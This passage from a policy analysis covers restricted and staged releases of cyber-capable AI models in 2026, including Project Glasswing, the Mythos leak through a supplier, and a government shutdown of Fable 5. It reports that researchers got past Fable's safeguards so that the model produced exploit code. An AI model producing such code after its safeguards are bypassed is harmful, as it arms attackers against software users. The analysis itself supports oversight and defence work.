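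The rule makes it harder for an excluded company to get access by creating a foreign branch. But it also denies access to honest employees because of a risk created by the government of their company's owner, and it does not catch an investor who has great influence with only a 40% share. Ownership records are incomplete in many countries, so the rule is likely to work better against large companies with well-known owners than against small front companies.

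### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Admission rules failed to keep outsiders away from Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and a person familiar with the matter, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had started using the model on the day of the announcement. One member of the group was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

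The group had used Mythos regularly and still had access at the time of the report, so the unauthorised use lasted at least two weeks. The group did not use the model for cybersecurity, according to The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* relayed that members were building simple websites. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

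Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's environment and had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems. The investigation was still open when these reports appeared, so it is unclear when the access ended and whether the claim about other models was true. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's main page, does not mention the incident, although the company updated the page in October.

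Nobody reported any damage, but this was still a serious failure of the access limit. Anthropic had said it didn't plan to make the model generally available, and people it had never approved used it for two weeks. Better checks on Glasswing's members would not necessarily have prevented this, because the access came through a supplier, not a customer. The group's requests also seem to have been harmless, such as making a website, so a classifier that looks for attacks would have been unlikely to block them. The developer also needed to notice that the requests came from unapproved people.

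David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If each of 3,000 people had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. For 75 people, the limit for one organisation with Red Team Access, it would be about 7%. Limiting users per organisation therefore helps, but adding many organisations brings back much of the risk.

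Lindner also assumed that China must already have the model if an online group could get it. That is possible, but the incident isn't evidence of it. Tech Brew argued more cautiously that a limited release doesn't work if its perimeter isn't secure. This is still slightly overstated, because a restriction that a few people get around leaves far fewer users than a public release, though how much protection remains depends on who those people are.

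### Who had to wait

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's critical infrastructure, was not using Mythos while the unauthorised group was, according to an Axios report that Tech Brew summarised. The National Security Agency, whose work includes foreign intelligence, already had the model. Anthropic had said it was discussing Mythos with US officials, and the White House was reportedly preparing a version for other agencies, but this did not help CISA's staff look for flaws in April.

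Anthropic first admitted 11 outside launch partners, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June it added about 150 more, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, about eight weeks after the launch.

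Anthropic defended its choice of partners by estimating that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible starting point when few organisations can have access. One repair to a popular browser protects all its users, whereas reaching 100 million people through local utilities with 10,000 customers each would mean admitting 10,000 of them. But choosing partners this way favours large companies that already have good security teams, when a small water company may need more help than any of them.

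The wait may have done harm. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Repairing some of those flaws also protects outsiders who use the same software, but a small company benefited much less if no partner had a reason to examine its software.

Anthropic responded by widening the programme and offering some of the benefits without direct access. In June it said it would prioritise infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers, though IDM noted that new partners first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. In August it added Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. SecurityWeek reported at the time that broader access for verified professionals would follow within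 weeks, and the new tiers arrived on 6 October. Two days later Anthropic (2026) launched free, regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help infrastructure operators. It acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

OpenAI committed $1 billion to its own effort, Daybreak. Local governments, infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register for access, training and technical help, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. Training may matter as much as access for these groups, because finding flaws helps an organisation little if it has nobody to fix them.

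Small firms with the right evidence can now get access to Anthropic's middle tier, but individual researchers can't, however good their record. The rule has some justification, since an organisation can supervise its staff and control their devices. But a company may bring 75 users into the programme, while an independent researcher brings only one. A researcher who has responsibly reported flaws for years could also be a smaller risk than a new employee at an approved firm. OpenAI has already made exceptions for some individuals, but doesn't let others apply for one.

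Anthropic moved its early Glasswing partners into Specialized Access, its least restricted tier, without a new review for the models they already used. New applicants must prove that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what work they can't do with Red Team Access. Moving the early partners avoided interrupting their work, but it would be fairer to ask them to meet the same requirements within a set period.

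## Staging a release and delaying publication

Delaying access to a model is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time. The developer can finish its tests and strengthen its safeguards. Software makers can repair flaws the model has found, and organisations at risk can install the repairs before attackers get a similar tool. A staged release leaves time for this work by giving the model to successively larger groups or by releasing successively stronger versions. Delayed publication means holding back a paper, code or weights for a time after the result exists.

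### How long a delay has to last

The preparation has to finish within the lead time, which is the period between a restricted release and the day an equal capability is available without the restriction. For a single software flaw, the condition is:

f + v + r + i ≤ L

Here f is the number of days it takes to find the flaw, v to verify and report it, r to write a repair and i to install the repair on users' machines. L is the lead time in days.

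Suppose L = 180, f = 20, v = 30, r = 60 and i = 90. The work takes 200 days, so attackers have 20 days in which to exploit the flaw. Halving the search time saves 10 days, which still leaves attackers 10 days. Halving the installation time instead saves 45 days, and the work finishes 25 days early. A better model mostly reduces f, so a developer that gives defenders only a model may not shorten the slowest steps.

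The condition applies to each flaw separately. A browser that updates itself may be safe within weeks, while a hospital scanner with the same faulty code stays exposed for years, so a delay can work for some users but not others. The developer also has to guess the lead time, L, because a rival usually decides when it ends. After that, a smaller share of the harm depends on the restricted model alone, so restricting it is less useful.

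### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried a staged release with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. When it announced the model on 14 February 2019, it said it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, then released the larger ones over the next nine months.

| Release in 2019 | Number of weights |
|---|---|
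| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI shared larger versions of the model early with a few research groups. For example, researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed text it generated, and a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it.

Others were building their own versions. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy of the largest model but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a replication with 1.5 billion weights, which they said would cost about $50,000 to train. The lead time for the full model was thus 189 days, and OpenAI withheld its version for another 75. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to give other developers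 an example of a complete staged release.

Irene Solaiman, who later devised the release gradient, led OpenAI's study of the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. In Cornell's surveys, readers rated the largest version's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. A detector recognised the largest version's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI considered the detector too unreliable to use on its own.

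These results support releasing the largest version, since it was hardly more convincing than one already public. They are much weaker evidence that the delay prevented any harm. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or people may have misused it without anyone noticing. The preparation also had no clear end point, because readers' tendency to believe well-written lies can't be patched like a software flaw.

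### Project Glasswing

A delay suits software flaws better because programmers can usually repair them. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, many of which had already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks. The partners were to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws and fix what they found. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Most of this support was for using the model, although repairing flaws later proved slower than finding them.

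On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to its restricted cybersecurity AI programme, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026).

Anthropic also needed the time to develop safeguards. It planned to try new ones on a less dangerous Opus model before relying on them for models like Mythos. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent such models from causing severe harm. On 2 June it wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed for general access. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview.

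Anthropic seems unlikely to have built the missing safeguards in a week. It said in its June post that the difficulty was making them both strong and precise, and Fable's classifiers were imprecise at launch. Anthropic probably decided that releasing a model publicly with too many false alarms was better than waiting longer.

The 63-day delay applied only to ordinary work such as programming. Defenders with access to Mythos kept their advantage in advanced cybersecurity after the public release on 9 June, as long as Fable's classifiers worked, because the classifiers passed advanced cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

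### Flaws found and flaws repaired

After a month and a half, most of the first partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

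The later figure of at least 129,000 covers verified flaws that partners found between April and July. CNA reported that the figure came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That projection could be too high if partners with more to report were more likely to answer. CNA didn't report how many of these flaws were repaired, so the figure doesn't measure how much safer the partners became.

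Anthropic keeps a separate count for its own search of open-source software. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the totals shown on Anthropic's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
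| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair grew from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers repaired 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two counts, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate, repairing the rest would take almost four years. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports Anthropic sent without an outside check may be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Many of the reports were also too recent for anyone to have acted on them.

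Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic checked the other 1,862 flaws before they were reported. For each flaw, one firm reproduced the problem, judged its severity and wrote the report. By November, Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. The maintainers, often volunteers, were already receiving many poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Severe flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average.

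Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Neither the partners' total nor the open-source total includes these repairs.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questioned Anthropic's records about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws, but Anthropic's more detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the maintainers were right, Anthropic had overstated both the danger of the backlog and the model's achievement.

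Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the reviewed findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than repairs. This evidence is weaker, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a withdrawal can mean that somebody already knew about the flaw or that Anthropic edited the entry. But the same page counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix as real findings, so a high rate doesn't mean that Anthropic found that many new flaws worth repairing.

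A repair also doesn't protect anyone until it reaches their machine. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, produced working attacks from Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It did so for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic's count of repaired flaws leaves out the last step, getting the repair onto users' machines, which is i in the condition above.

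### Estimates of the lead time

Anthropic can't know when an attacker will have an unrestricted model as good as Mythos Preview. The lag between open-weight models and the best hosted ones gives a useful approximation, since users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, it did about as well as hosted models from four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a hosted model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore put the gap between open-weight and hosted models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2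 similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February.

AISI warned that its result didn't predict how quickly open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. The next evidence came from Epoch AI, a research group that rates models' cyber capabilities with an index called the Cyber ECI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best hosted models had reached on this index six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI published this estimate on 16 October, according to its *Open-weight models*.

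In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that open-weight models lagged hosted ones by about three months in general ability. He compares the date a model's weights became public with the release date of the earliest generally available hosted model that scores at least as high on a fixed index. A Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, gives the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the time. It was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, with both counts starting on 1 September. The lag grew because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

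The cybersecurity and general estimates use different models, tests and dates, so they don't establish that open models are three months further behind in hacking than in everything else. Epoch AI estimated that the general lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

The choice of test can also change the measured lead considerably. In October Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, revised its main index to give 60% of the weight to tests that are private or have hidden answers. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reported that the gap between the leading model and the best open one widened from 3 points to 12. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so those tests probably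 make the lead time look shorter than it is.

Most people who download a leading open model can't run it either. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* described a configuration for Kimi K3 with at least 64 specialised processors. This slows down an amateur more than a state or a criminal group that can rent servers. The lead time can also be shorter than any of these estimates. Forum members began using Mythos Preview without permission on the day it was announced, so the lead time over them was zero.

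### A timeline from 7 April

The following timeline puts these estimates beside what happened. It assumes that the measured lags also apply to Mythos, which is uncertain.

| Date in 2026 | Days since 7 April | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Actual |
| 9 June | 63 | Fable 5 is available to everyone, with safeguards | Actual |
| 6 July | 90 | The usual 90-day disclosure period ends for a flaw found on 7 April | Calculated |
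| 28 August | 143 | Z.ai is due to publish GLM-5.3's weights | Planned |
| 10 September | 156 | An open model matches Fable 5's general ability | 93-day lag, counted from 9 June |
| 7 October | 183 | An open model matches Mythos Preview in cybersecurity | Six-month lag |
| 2 November | 209 | Maintainers have repaired 629 of 5,087 reported open-source flaws | Actual |
| 7 November | 214 | An open model matches Mythos Preview in cybersecurity | Seven-month lag |

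Raschka's estimate has to start from 9 June because it compares open models with hosted ones that anyone can use. Starting from 7 April would ignore the two months of restricted access and wrongly give 9 July.

On these assumptions, Glasswing's partners had six or seven months. That was enough time for Mozilla to repair its browser, which most people update automatically, but too short for most of the reported open-source flaws. Five days before the later deadline, maintainers had repaired only 12% of them. If the low end of AISI's range, four months, applied to Mythos, the deadline would have been 7 August.

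GLM-5.3 may have ended the lead time earlier than the six-month estimate. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it under controlled conditions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. Fable's results are a poor proxy for Mythos's if Fable's classifiers were on during the test.

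In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months supports this if the months are counted back from mid-October, which leads to March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August leads to January or February, which would mean that GLM-5.3 was still weaker than Mythos.

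Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders very little time. Maintainers needed two weeks on average just to patch a severe flaw that Mythos Preview had found, which would leave no time to find the flaw or install the patch. The delay may have been more useful for testing the model before Z.ai gave up control of it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the indefinite registration requirement that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable cyber models.

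### Did the delay matter?

A restriction like Glasswing can be useful even if everyone expects it to fail in six months, because it gives defenders that time to prepare. Some observers think that open-weight models make such a restriction pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was no longer possible to keep abilities like Mythos's in well-meaning hands. This was reasonable as a prediction, but the best open model at the time was closer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos. Uren's argument is also a reason not to rely on a permanent restriction, rather than a reason to reject a temporary one.

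Lambert raised a more serious objection a few weeks before the October article, writing that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence of great harm. At the end of October, Lambert still largely held this view but was less sure of it, after a wave of critical flaws in widely used software and reports that incident responders were under strain.

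The quiet first month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that releasing the same capability in April would have been harmless. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Glasswing's partners had been searching for flaws for almost five months and had found at least 129,000. Attackers in April would have faced software without any of the resulting repairs. The quiet month is equally weak evidence that Glasswing prevented a disaster, because attackers may have needed more time to learn to use the new model.

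### When publication helps attackers more

Developers face a similar decision about papers and code. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that publishing research open to misuse helps attackers cause harm but also helps other people prevent it. Publication is a net benefit for security only when the second effect is larger.

Computer security researchers usually expect that result for software flaws, because one patch can protect millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same conclusion holds in their field when they borrow the idea of disclosure. If a paper explains how to make more convincing fake recordings, for instance, no patch can enable everyone to hear that they are fake. Detection software may help, but people have to use it, and forgers can adapt.

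By their argument, a delay is most useful when a defence exists but takes time to build and install, as with most of Glasswing's flaws. If defenders can act immediately, the developer gains little by waiting. If there is no good defence, waiting only postpones the harm, and the developer has to decide whether the knowledge is safe to publish at all.

This reasoning compares attackers with defenders and leaves out the other benefits of research. A paper that slightly helps attackers might still be worth publishing if it leads to better medicines.

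### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. They published a detailed outline of the method but not the code or weights. Researchers could run the model on a free website for non-commercial work, at first with only 10 predictions a day and a limited choice of molecules.

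More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*, whose rules normally require authors to make such code available. Within a week of publication, Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November, 187 days after the paper, and gave academic researchers the weights on request.

By then others had built similar models from the published description. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, and Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 on 9 September, 124 days after the paper. The delay thus kept rivals without a comparable model for about four months. Later in November researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 under a licence that, unlike AlphaFold 3's, allows commercial use, which gave drug companies a less restricted alternative.

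Google DeepMind said it had consulted more than 50 experts, including specialists in biosecurity, before releasing AlphaFold 3. But Isomorphic Labs was also using the model to develop drugs, so it had a commercial reason to keep outsiders from doing the same. The six-month delay did not obviously give anyone time to finish a defence, so it was much less convincing as a safety measure than Glasswing, although the limits on the website may have prevented some misuse.

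### Checking withheld results

The signatories objected mainly on scientific grounds, because without the code other researchers couldn't run AlphaFold 3 on molecules they chose, check the program for errors or confirm that it performed as the company claimed in the paper. The website allowed some tests, but the same company decided which tests were possible. The independent versions showed that the general method worked but couldn't confirm AlphaFold 3's own results, since a different program might succeed or fail for different reasons.

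A developer can answer part of this objection by giving the code to a journal's reviewers in confidence. That would let a few experts check the result during the delay, though other scientists would still have to trust them.

Glasswing has the same problem. Security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he also complained that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic has a better reason to withhold details than Google DeepMind had with AlphaFold 3, because a precise description of an unpatched flaw could help attackers immediately. It follows the usual industry practice of waiting to publish details until 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner.

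Anthropic's ledger lets outsiders check some things in the meantime. For each finding, it contains a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Any change to the description would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company didn't rewrite them after posting the hash. But a matching hash doesn't prove that a flaw is real or serious. The best evidence for that is a repair or a severity rating from the software's own maintainers, and Garrity used the maintainers' ratings to challenge Anthropic's.

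### Delays for competition and for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. It was also reluctant to publish work that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look worse than others. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave the affected companies time to fix them first.

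An embargo of this kind can last as long as Glasswing's lead time without making anyone safer. It may do some harm, because a paper about a model's weaknesses is useful to people who depend on that model. Outsiders can't easily tell from a delay's length whether it is commercial or protective. A developer that wants people to believe its safety reasons should say what work is planned for the delay, who will do it and what will end the delay.

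OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced the model in March 2025 and later moved its release from June to later in the summer because of an unexpected research result. On 11 July he postponed it again, without a new date, because OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas.

OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement. The company reported that the larger model did not reach the High threshold for biology or cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, even after staff trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it. Such a delay is easier to plan than Glasswing because the developer can finish the work without waiting for thousands of maintainers and users. The wait also did users little harm, since they could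 already download capable models from other developers, such as DeepSeek's R1.

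## When a government sets the limits

Developers usually choose their own tiers and release dates, but in June 2026 the US government became involved in both. On 2 June President Donald Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of powerful models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what companies may send abroad, to bar foreign nationals from two models that Anthropic had already released.

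### The executive order of 2 June

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) describes the review. Officials first develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials. A developer may then ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to better protect critical infrastructure.

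The 30 days end when the partners get the model, even if the public gets it later. A developer that planned to give partners access on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can then have the model before its public release.

Developers don't have to take part in the review, and under the order officials may not use it as authority to require licensing, preclearance or permits. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary review could leave gaps if a major developer stays out, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

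The order also aims to widen access. Trump told officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Organisations of this kind had to wait longest for Mythos.

Trump gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The government intervened in two companies' releases before they had finished.

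### The Fable and Mythos shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to a few Project Glasswing partners, on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, it received a Commerce Department order to suspend access for foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, including those inside the United States and on the company's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in Fortune at 12:25 a.m. the next day.

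The order did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, had produced code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

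Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed nothing special. In its tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, what Amazon found added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and matching one set of results doesn't rule out that the bypass could have produced something worse. But Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to every developer. That is hard to dispute, because no developer has safeguards that resist every such attempt.

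Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented in a second letter on 26 June. He exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under the original controls.

In the meantime, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. DW cited a letter in which Lutnick linked the decision to promises from Anthropic, such as looking for security risks before others reported them. Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to help test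 them.

| Period in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government |

Mythos, the more dangerous model, became available again before Fable. Mythos had few customers and Anthropic knew who they were, whereas Fable had been open to anyone with an account.

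### How precisely a developer can switch off access

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but it can only single out users it can tell apart from others. Anthropic could block an account, a product or a cloud platform, but its records did not reliably show who was a US citizen. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but a Canadian engineer in Seattle may share an office network, or even a company account, with American colleagues.

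A hurried check would not have solved the problem. Suppose a model has one million users, 600,000 of them foreign nationals, and the check identifies 99% of those. The remaining 6,000 could still use the model, and each might put the developer in breach of the order. The developer would therefore have good reason to block every user.

Lutnick's second letter avoided the difficulty by naming organisations and exempting their foreign employees. Anthropic then only had to know which organisation an account belonged to. A government that wants a narrow restriction can likewise define it by something the developer already records. Otherwise it has to give the developer time to collect the information.

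In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Checking nationality is manageable for a trusted tier, where applicants already show identity documents or company records. Asking everyone who uses a chatbot for a passport would be much more intrusive and would create a large store of documents for thieves to target.

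### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June, the same day Lutnick allowed Mythos to return. The government had approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the government's role more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and had shared the participants' names with officials. If the government did approve each company, it could also have rejected any of them.

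The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack without human help. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve customers one by one.

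Axios reported on 8 July that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the model during the preview while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*), after a 13-day preview. Counting the earlier month, the process closely resembled the order's design, although the framework did not yet exist. The government got access first, then selected partners, and finally the public.

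OpenAI objected that this process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It agreed to the request because it thought that was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. Sam Altman later said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The delay may therefore have improved the product, though it is unclear from his remark how many of the changes made it safer.

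The partners had only thirteen days to find and repair flaws in their own software, so the preview was probably more useful for testing GPT-5.6's safeguards.

### Is remote use an export?

Export controls were written for goods, software and technical information that move from one country to another. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States gives controlled technology to a foreign national. A hosted model fits neither case well. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights stay on a server in the United States, and that foreign users get access to a capability without possessing the technology.

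Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

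Mayer Brown found several problems with using these powers to restrict remote access. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Members of Congress had also introduced the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power. The second power concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to foreigners everywhere, including citizens of close allies.

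The government still has an argument. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Reddie adds that the export rules are flexible and that giving someone access to a capable model can resemble giving them technical knowledge. This comparison is strongest for particular answers, such as working exploit code sent to a foreign agency, which is much like the technical information that governments already control. That would justify blocking such answers, but it wouldn't justify stopping a Canadian from using Fable to edit a letter.

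Under a broad reading, any firm that offers AI through the cloud might need a licence to serve foreign customers or employ foreign engineers. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) warns that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most of the leading labs' engineers out of their best models, because up to 70% of the technical staff were born abroad. This overstates the effect, since many people born abroad have become US citizens, but losing even a fifth of an engineering team would disrupt a company.

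Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its legal authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls within weeks, which may give the court a reason not to decide the question.

### Are model weights speech?

Requiring a licence to publish model weights would raise a constitutional problem that limiting hosted access largely avoids. US courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require government permission before someone can speak or publish. If weights count as speech, a licensing rule for open-weight models could be a prior restraint.

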